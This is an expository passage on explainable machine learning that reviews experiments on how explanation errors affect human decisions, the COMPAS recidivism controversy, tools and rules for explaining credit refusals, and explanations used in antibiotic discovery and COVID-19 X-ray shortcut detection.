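Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how errors in explanations affect people's ability to predict a model's decisions. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on a peak or valley placed at random among many similar but irrelevant bumps. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that mattered, but participants had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without it.

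For some participants, the highlighted region matched the real one completely. For others, the researchers shifted it so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Average accuracy in the four groups was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, respectively, and guessing would have scored 50%. The result for 85% overlap was inconclusive because the confidence interval for the difference from full overlap ran from 15 points worse to 2 points better. The explanations had lost most of their value at 70% overlap, so accuracy fell only slightly further at 55%.

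Even with a perfect explanation (full overlap), only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue more generally in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase user satisfaction, whether or not they are correct. A lender therefore should not rely on a survey of its loan officers to find out whether its explanations work. It could instead have them study applications with explanations and then predict the ensemble's decisions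 on new ones.

These percentages measure something different from a surrogate's fidelity. At 85% overlap, every heatmap was slightly misplaced, whereas a surrogate with 85% fidelity matches the model on most cases and contradicts it on the rest. Baer and colleagues also chose a task in which prior knowledge didn't help, while a loan officer might know enough to notice that an explanation makes no sense.

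### Rejecting wrong advice

Doctors' extensive prior knowledge did not protect them in an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. Each read nine vignettes describing the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They assessed the first two patients without AI advice and the next six with AI predictions.

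Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the model had used, and 231 to see only predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were 73% accurate. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

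| Source of the predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, the clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points they had lost to biased advice, and this improvement was not significant. Jabbour had expected the problem to be obvious, because the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, such as bone. Unlike the law students, who were misled by what their explanation left out, the clinicians were shown evidence of the problem and mostly did not act on it. Measuring an explanation's fidelity would not detect this kind of failure.

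Explanations can also improve decisions on average without helping people to spot errors. Suppose that a model's yes-or-no advice is right in a fraction a of cases, and that an explanation makes people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice by the same amount, Δ. Their accuracy rises by aΔ from the right advice and falls by (1 − a)Δ from the wrong advice, a net change of (2a − 1)Δ. If an ensemble is right on 75% of loan applications and its explanations make loan officers 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, their accuracy rises by 5 points, even though they accept more wrong advice. For a group of applicants on whom the ensemble is right only 40% of the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy by 2 points.

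An experiment with 240 people fits this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Plain-language explanations made participants' decisions more accurate by making them follow the advice more, whether or not it was right. The explanations did not make errors easier to detect.

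Part of the problem may be that participants in most experiments never learn whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the two alone. When participants received explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they received both, it did better by 0.30, but the 95% interval included zero.

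Those figures do not prove that feedback makes explanations useful. Only 10 of the studies gave any feedback on outcomes, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. If feedback does matter, lending is a bad setting for learning from explanations, because lenders see outcomes late and only for approved applicants.

Some experiments have had better results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analysed a study in which people tried to identify deceptive texts, a task they did badly without help. Three types of explanation raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial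 intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but that clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong.

Explanations probably help most when they contain information that people lack and can check. Research that Mishra and colleagues cite suggests that whether people can verify a claim predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. If an explanation mentions two missed payments, a loan officer can easily check the applicant's records, but it is much harder to check a claim that missed payments added 20 points to the predicted risk.

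Explanations did little to improve some specialists' accuracy beyond what AI predictions alone achieved. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, predictions raised clinicians' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each class, from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations produced no significant further gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps, and the last increase was not significant.

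### Telling readers about the error

A lender could print the surrogate's measured error beside each explanation and hope that loan officers would adjust how much they rely on the explanation. There is very little evidence on whether this works. The closest experiments tested disclosure of other kinds of uncertainty.

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) asked people to accept or reject wines using a model's quality score and a LIME-style explanation. Some of the chemical measurements were uncertain, and one version of the explanation showed the resulting uncertainty in each feature's contribution. The 131 participants in the analysis took about 20% longer per wine with this version than with an ordinary explanation, but they did not trust the system more or make more correct decisions. They did trust it more with a version that reduced the contributions of the uncertain features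 and gave more weight to the others.

The experiment could not show whether disclosure helps people reject bad advice, because the researchers used only cases in which the system did well. Also, the uncertainty came from the measurements rather than from a mismatch between the explanation and the model, which can occur even when every measurement is exact.

Explanations may also weaken other warnings. *Why not both?* (2023) told participants how confident a model was in each prediction and how often it was wrong overall. Once participants knew the error rates, they no longer placed extra trust in confident predictions. Adding explanations restored the influence of confident predictions, even for a type of prediction that the model often got wrong. An officer who knows that an ensemble is unreliable for self-employed applicants might likewise forget this after reading a sensible explanation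 of one such case.

Showing people an opposing argument has had more success. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), participants who saw one explanation supporting a prediction and another opposing it relied on wrong predictions less than those who saw a single explanation, and their accuracy did not fall significantly. But they also agreed with the model less overall and reported the least trust, so the opposing explanation may have made them more sceptical in general without helping them recognise errors.

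People can also mistake something for a sign of reliability. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate assessments based on a car's photographs and its specifications. Participants followed the system's advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had made the advice right equally often whether or not they agreed. When the assessments disagreed, participants behaved much as they did without them.

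None of these experiments varied what people knew about a surrogate's fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani's description suggests that the law students saw the fidelity of their explanations, but fidelity was above 97% in every case, so the effect of disclosing a low figure is unknown. An officer also couldn't use an average error rate to identify which explanations are wrong, so withholding an explanation when the surrogate and the ensemble disagree is safer than printing a warning.

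### What short experiments leave out

The people in these experiments were mostly not doing their normal jobs. Law students do not set bail, and their answers had no effect on whether anyone went to jail. The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study had no training in estimating a fetus's age by eye. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers viewed images one at a time on their own devices and could not go back to an earlier image until the end of the examination. Their accuracy was lower than expected. On a real ward, a doctor who doubts a model's advice can order another test or ask a colleague.

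Practice could change the results in either direction. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study lasts one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Over several months, professionals might learn which explanations suggest a problem. They might also stop reading them, especially if the model is rarely wrong. Experiments usually include a lot of wrong advice so that researchers can measure how people respond to it, which may make participants more alert than they would be at work. The review of human–AI collaboration in health care found that time pressure and reassuring explanations sometimes contributed to over-reliance. Participants in an online task may have no patients waiting and may not be tired from a long shift.

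A lender could get more relevant evidence by testing its own loan officers. It could give them past applications with known outcomes, assign some officers at random to see the surrogate's error rate, and repeat the test over several months. The sample should include many cases in which the ensemble was wrong and others in which the surrogate misdescribed it. The lender should score those cases separately, because officers who follow the ensemble more often could raise their overall accuracy while catching fewer of its mistakes.

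## Observed use: recidivism scores and credit decisions

In many US courts, judges see a risk score when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole. One of the most widely used is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe calculates it from the answers to 137 questions, which come from either defendants or their criminal records, and reports it on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records to test whether COMPAS was biased against Black people. According to ProPublica, Northpointe disclosed that its formula included education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

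### What ProPublica's surrogate could show

ProPublica could not run COMPAS on invented defendants, so it fitted a surrogate, a regression that predicted the scores from race, age, sex, criminal history and whether the defendant later reoffended. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher risk score for future crime of any kind and 77% more likely to get one for future violent crime. ProPublica wrote that the test "isolated the effect of race".

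A regression can do that only if it treats the other features correctly. Suppose a score depends only on age, and gives 7 points at age 20, 4 at 30 and 3 at 40. In one racial group, half the defendants are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in the other group is 30. A regression that assumes every year of age has the same effect can reproduce all the scores with the formula 10 − 0.2 × age, plus 1 point for members of the first group. Its fidelity is perfect, but the score does not depend on race, and the extra point only corrects the error caused by the wrong assumption about age.

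Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that ProPublica's regression went wrong in this way because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. Northpointe's documentation also describes the raw score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales. If that were right, the lowest raw scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would lie on a straight line. In the Broward data, the lowest general score instead falls by 0.056 points a year until age 33, by 0.032 until 50, and by 0.021 after that. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, so a regression that gets the effect of age wrong could attribute part of that effect to race.

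Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the general score. The best method's typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it, and three other methods also did almost as well without race. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

This conclusion is less secure than their criticism of ProPublica, because it also relies on surrogates. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse, and only Northpointe could check their assumptions against the real formula. A small change in average error can also hide a difference that matters to defendants. If half the defendants belonged to one racial group, a gap of about 0.24 points between the groups would be enough to reduce the error from 0.520 to 0.506. Among younger defendants,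 a four-year difference in age has the same effect on the score as that gap. Race is not one of the 137 questions, but the missing answers about jobs and schooling could produce such a gap.

A surrogate model that fits COMPAS well therefore does not show whether COMPAS uses race or a substitute for it, regardless of whether the surrogate includes race. Rudin and colleagues mention a more careful approach by Fisher and others, who considered all the models that closely approximate COMPAS and found which relied on race the most and the least. This gives a range of possible answers instead of one that depends on which surrogate the analyst happened to fit.

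### Unequal error rates

ProPublica's strongest evidence came from comparing COMPAS scores with outcomes, which requires neither a surrogate model nor knowledge of the formula. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

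*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates.

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false-positive rate by counting medium scores as high, and defended COMPAS under a different definition of fairness. One common alternative to equal false-positive rates requires that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. The two standards conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 30 of 100 in another. A score flags 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend, so a flag indicates the same risk in both. But the score wrongly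 flags 24 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (48%) and only 12 of the 70 in the second (17%).

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* added likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending. The error rates above give ratios of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants, so a higher score is weaker evidence of reoffending for Black defendants. ProPublica inferred that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. That would follow if both groups reoffended at the same rate, but the probability depends on each group's reoffending rate as well as the ratio.

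Rudin and colleagues reply that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. They also note that ProPublica's regression adjusted for age and criminal history, but its error rates did not. Unequal error rates can therefore arise without any use of race, which makes them poor evidence about which features cause the mistakes. The mistakes still do harm, because a person wrongly labeled as dangerous may stay in jail whatever the cause of the error, and the error rates are good evidence about who bears that harm.

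### A secret formula and a three-rule alternative

The usual excuse for relying on a surrogate is that no simple model is accurate enough. COMPAS had no such excuse. Rudin reports a rule list that the CORELS algorithm found in under a minute from the Broward data. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

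The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its true-positive and false-positive rates on the Broward data were similar to those of COMPAS. Reoffending is a noisy outcome, so the theory of Rashomon sets gives some reason to expect this result.

The rules may still be unfair. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the Broward data, and one rule applies only to men. But a defendant can see which factors the rules use and object to them, and a judge can check the prediction by hand.

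COMPAS was opaque mainly because it was secret. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, people could interpret the model if Northpointe published it. Working through 137 answers would be tedious, but people can understand a sum of weighted subscales. Publishing the model would have settled how the score used age and made the dispute over two sets of surrogates unnecessary.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, about three-quarters of 137-item questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found an error on his COMPAS form after he was denied parole, but he could not get the decision changed because he could not prove that the error had changed his score. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) lists possible violations of due process and the difficulty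 of checking inputs among the problems with secret commercial scores.

### A test of explanations for refused borrowers

Credit models are often complex and secret, but US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested whether existing tools can supply those reasons. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, ran the study with researchers at Stanford. Seven technology companies took part, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of LIME and SHAP.

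The researchers built four models of their own, rather than using a lender's, from the records of about 650,000 people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a set of boosted trees and a larger neural network used 652. The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused, and used each tool to estimate which four features had done most to cause each of 3,000 refusals.

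Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with very similar values on the four named features. If the model accepted that applicant, something other than those four features must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared the results with those for four randomly chosen features.

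| How the tool chose the reasons | Similar applicants accepted: complex models | Similar applicants accepted: logistic regression | Change in predicted risk: complex models | Change in predicted risk: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, features that raised the risk most | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| Random features | 33% | 27% | 0 points | +1 point |

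On the complex models, the best SHAP tools did much better than chance, but LIME did only slightly better than chance. The results depended heavily on whether a tool distinguished features that raised the risk from features that lowered it. Two of the SHAP tools ranked features only by the size of their contribution, so they could name a feature that had helped the applicant. With these tools, the model accepted about 19% of similar applicants. At least two of the three LIME tools also ignored this difference, which may explain part of LIME's poor score.

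Even with the best tool's four changes, only 15% of refused applicants would have been accepted. Many of them were far above the 10% threshold, and a model with hundreds of features gives little weight to any one of them. The companies also looked separately for changes that would get an applicant accepted within a year, and found that a few changes were often not enough for the complex models. An accurate list of reasons for a refusal may therefore not help the applicant get accepted.

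The tools also gave different reasons. For the complex models, two tools shared an average of 0.74 of the four features each selected, while pairs of the best SHAP tools shared 1.8. When Blattner and Spiess grouped features into 14 broader categories, such as severe delinquency or credit utilisation, those pairs shared 2.25 out of four. Some of the differences were therefore between features with nearly the same meaning, but an applicant could still receive a noticeably different letter depending on which good tool the lender had bought.

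These results are encouraging for the best tools, but they do not show that the tools' explanations are faithful. Any feature closely correlated with the real reason would do well on the first test, because applicants who match on one tend to match on the other. Blattner and Spiess acknowledge that they could only compare tools with one another and with simple benchmarks. They also had to mask the names of some features, so they could not test the last step, in which a lender turns technical features into the phrases that applicants read.

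The results also do not show that lenders need complex models. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, a much larger gap than on the FICO data. But the researchers did not try an explainable boosting machine or any other modern additive model. One company submitted a 20-feature model designed to be interpretable. The report does not show which result belongs to which company, but all six company models scored between 0.844 and 0.871, so this model must have closed at least about 47% of the gap between the logistic regression and the boosted trees.

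### What the law requires of a reason

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and prohibits lenders from leaving out a principal reason. Lenders must name the actual factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, but they need not explain how it counted against the applicant.

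This is a standard of faithfulness, so even a surrogate with perfect fidelity could fail it. However, the interpretation sets no acceptable error rate. Lenders may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for applicants who only just passed. They may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The choice of comparison group can change which factor is the main reason for a denial. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for credit use and 15 for length of credit history. Applicants who just passed average 25 and 20, so the applicant falls short by 15 and 5 points, and credit use is the main reason. All applicants average 22 and 32, so the shortfalls are 12 and 17, and credit history is the main reason. Both answers are true and both methods are permitted, but the methods assume that each factor has its own score.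 Boosted trees have no such scores, so the lender must first create them with a method like SHAP, which adds another choice.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that lenders could not use an algorithm that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which might not be possible for less interpretable models.

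The CFPB withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). On the same day, it withdrew another circular, which discussed lenders that pick reasons from a sample form even when those reasons do not match the real ones (CFPB, 2023). Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau's position that it should reissue such guidance only if it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

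The underlying duty to give refused applicants reasons remains. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B, and the summary of CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) does not list the notices among the changes. But according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Evidence like ProPublica's error rates, which measure outcomes, not intentions, therefore carries less weight under the regulation than it did. The accuracy of individual reasons matters more as a result, because those reasons are one of the few things a refused applicant still receives.

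European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not.

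The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation must be faithful to the model, as in the American rule. The court set no numerical standard either, so it is still unclear how much approximation error a European lender may tolerate in an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses the Act classes as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies when the decision significantly affects someone and no other EU law already gives them this right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, so when lenders have to comply in practice depends on the amended timetable.

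### Who chooses the explanation

A lender that has to explain a refusal also chooses the tool, the baseline and the wording. It may prefer an explanation that sounds ordinary and gives the applicant no grounds for a complaint, and it can look for one without lying by trying several tools. Suppose a model relies on a feature that would look bad in a refusal letter, and each tool has a 20% chance of leaving that feature out. If the tools erred independently, a lender that tried five would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that omitted it. Real tools tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers this chance, but Blattner and Spiess's results show that the tools disagree enough to give a lender plenty of choice.

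Someone reading a lender's letter can't tell whether an error in the stated reasons was accidental or deliberate, and explanations that look harmless can win people's trust. In the bail experiment, leaving race and gender out of the rules was enough to make most law students trust a classifier that used both. US courts have said that the duty to give reasons discourages discrimination because lenders know they will have to explain their decisions. This deterrent is much weaker if lenders can look at several explanations before choosing which to give.

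The makers of a model have a related conflict of interest. Rudin argues that the companies that profit from black boxes are unaffected by individual errors, even though a mistake in a score may keep a prisoner in prison for extra years. A company's own account of its model may also be wrong. If Rudin and colleagues are right about age, Northpointe's documentation misdescribed how COMPAS behaved in Broward County, and for years nobody outside the company could tell.

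Critics can have the opposite incentive. A journalist or a rival firm gains more from a surrogate that makes a model look biased than from one that makes it look unremarkable. Explanations from either side deserve more trust if the people who produced them chose the method before seeing the results and let others repeat the analysis. It also helps to know who funded the research. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre helped pay for FinRegLab's project, although the industry did not welcome some of the project's findings.

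### Access, disclosure and mandated simple models

Auditors who can run a model can test the owner's explanation by changing one input at a time and seeing how the score changes. This avoids the enormous samples that outsiders need to check local explanations from decisions alone. Blattner and Spiess also suggest simulating a model's behaviour on hypothetical groups of applicants, which a regulator could do before a lender uses the model. These tests don't require publishing the model, so a confidentiality agreement can protect trade secrets.

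Few outsiders have the data needed to audit a lender. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited lending decisions with loan-level data from a major US financial technology company, but companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer such access. An auditor whom the lender hires and can dismiss also has a reason to be lenient, so access works best when a regulator or court can order it and choose the auditor. In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice similarly held that a company claiming its information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

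Publishing the formula is easier and lets everyone check it. That would have been enough for COMPAS. With boosted trees that use 652 features, it would help researchers, but a refused applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Companies also object that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to game, since improving it would mean becoming a better risk. That is persuasive when the score depends on paying off debts, which lenders can verify, but less so when it depends on a questionnaire that asks how hard it is to find a well-paid job, because a defendant can give a different answer.

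A mandate to use a simple model whenever one performs equally well would remove the need for an approximate explanation. The main objection is that companies will not invest in models they cannot keep secret. Rudin and colleagues accept that Northpointe spent years on research and that protecting such work is normally reasonable. But they argue that the justice system does not need to accept secrecy in return for this research, because academics have built equally accurate models for free. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum for a public model, and treating the sale of a black box as a kind of false advertising if an equally accurate simple model exists.

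Rudin argues that the harm from a flawed high-stakes decision outweighs the extra cost of building a simple model, though the harm usually falls on someone other than the company that would pay for the model. Rudin concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from work that would benefit society.

The case for requiring simple models is strong for recidivism scores, where a model with three rules did as well as a commercial product. The evidence is mixed for credit decisions, and a lender with a better complex model could fairly object to a ban on such models. The lender would have less reason to object to reporting the best simple model's accuracy and giving a regulator enough access to test the complex model and the reasons the lender sends to applicants.

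## Observed use: scientific discovery and medicine

Post-hoc explanations of a neural network's predictions are easier to defend in chemistry than in lending, because a chemist can test them in the laboratory, while a refused borrower can rarely check the reasons in a lender's letter. In chemistry, an explanation only has to suggest a good experiment, and nobody has to believe it until the results are in.

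### A new class of antibiotics

More and more bacteria are becoming resistant to existing antibiotics, and conventional searches no longer produce new kinds efficiently. Wong and Collins (2023), in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, describe their team's search for one. The team tested whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and whether it killed three types of human cell. It then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict these results from a compound's structure.

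The team ran the networks on 12,076,365 compounds. It kept the 3,646 that had high predicted activity against the bacterium, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and properties suitable for a medicine.

The networks gave each compound a score but no reason for it, so the team searched 380 of the remaining compounds for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that accounts for a large share of the score. The search repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and scores what is left. Compounds with the same rationale form a possible structural class.

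Laboratory tests on this subset showed that the approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries. The team then focused on one rationale shared by two of the compounds. Both worked against multidrug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*, and one also reduced MRSA in two mouse models of infection. Further experiments indicated that the compounds disrupt the pH gradient across the bacterial membrane. In Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong calls the evidence for this mechanism "pretty strong" and reports no substantial damage to human cell membranes. Nobody had yet tested the compounds in people.

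The team could have chosen both compounds for laboratory testing from the networks' scores alone. The rationale suggested that a shared part of the two molecules was responsible, which gives chemists a class of compounds to explore instead of two isolated hits. A wrong rationale would only have led to some failed tests, but if the search misses a correct one, the error is harder to notice because nobody tests that class. Because the team chose its most promising rationale to study in detail, that rationale's success does not show how often rationales are right.

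### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they relied on. Many of the published networks were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and about 112,000 negative images from a single American hospital system. As a result, any consistent difference between the sources perfectly separated positive images from negative ones.

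The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images did just as badly on images from the original sources. These tests revealed the failure but did not show its cause. Neither a smaller network nor a logistic regression on features extracted by a network narrowed the gap, which suggested that the networks' complexity was not to blame. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. This suggested that the cause was not Spanish patients who had been diagnosed by laboratory test but had normal-looking X-rays.

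The researchers used saliency maps to narrow down which features the model might be relying on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers labeling the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the outline of the heart. The researchers also trained a second type of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as it should, but it often also added or removed side markers and altered the image edges.

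The tests with planted faults showed that maps can highlight a hospital tag that the network ignores, so a highlighted marker does not prove that a network relies on it. To test for reliance, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing them by about 280. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Because these figures come from a single pair of images, they show that a marker can dominate a prediction, but not how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from markers.

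The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to appear nearer the top of the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. Unlike the markers, this difference was similar in the Spanish data. A network that relied on shoulder position would keep some of its accuracy at the new hospitals, so DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data may not expose a bad model.

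The table shows what the explanations contributed to the main conclusions of both studies and what other evidence the researchers needed.

| Conclusion | Contribution of the explanation | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two compounds belong to a new class of antibiotics | Identified the part they share | Tests on bacteria, human cells and mice |
| The compounds disrupt the bacterial membrane's pH gradient | None | Laboratory studies of the mechanism |
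| The X-ray networks do badly at new hospitals | None | Images from those hospitals |
| The networks rely on side markers | Suggested the markers | Swapping the markers |
| Side markers are not signs of disease | None | Knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from |
| The networks rely on positioning, which outside tests may miss | Suggested the shoulders | Moving the shoulders and comparing the datasets |

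Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone builds a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to classify images as positive or negative from a single irrelevant property. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This kind of check covers only the properties that someone thought to test. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and shortcuts were a major reason, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

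### Learning from approximations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists have always learned from models they know to be partly false. On this view, an approximate explanation can provide knowledge if its users state its limits and test its implications. Oh calls this principle "bounded factivity".

Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue in type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has centred on beta cells, which make insulin, but explanations of the best model pointed to two other types of hormone-producing cell and to nerve structures. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of cells that make the pancreas's hormones. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index. The researchers suggested that chemical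 signals from the fat cells affect the islets.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the antibiotics. The shorter distance is consistent with fat cells harming the islets, but also with diabetes changing the surrounding tissue. If the measurements used the tissue the model was trained on, they would also be less independent than a test on new patients. Oh considers the findings genuine contributions to understanding how the disease develops, but for now they are better described as promising hypotheses.

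Oh also compares accepting an approximate explanation to accepting a simple model. People accept simple models even though they only approximate the world, just as an explanation only approximates the complex model. The comparison omits that a surrogate's own error can add to the complex model's error.

The defence also depends on stating the limits, and Oh concedes that the paper does not turn "bounded factivity" into measurable criteria. A fidelity score on stated inputs would provide one such limit, but it would not measure how well the model represents the disease.

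### From the model to the phenomenon

Oh later set out what the defence cannot support, in a paper with Jin titled *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026). They ask whether a reliable model and a faithful explanation are together enough to show how a phenomenon works. Researchers judge reliability by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the process that produces the outcomes, so perfect results on both leave that process unknown.

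They develop the example of positioning in X-rays. Suppose that, at every hospital researchers can reach, sick patients lie differently from healthy ones. One network detects disease in the lungs and another detects the patient's position. Both make the same prediction for every patient, so no accuracy test can distinguish them, and data from more hospitals will help only if position and disease are not linked in the same way there. A faithful explanation of the second network would show that it relies on position. A radiologist would recognise this as a shortcut, but a scientist studying a poorly understood disease might mistake an equivalent feature for a discovery.

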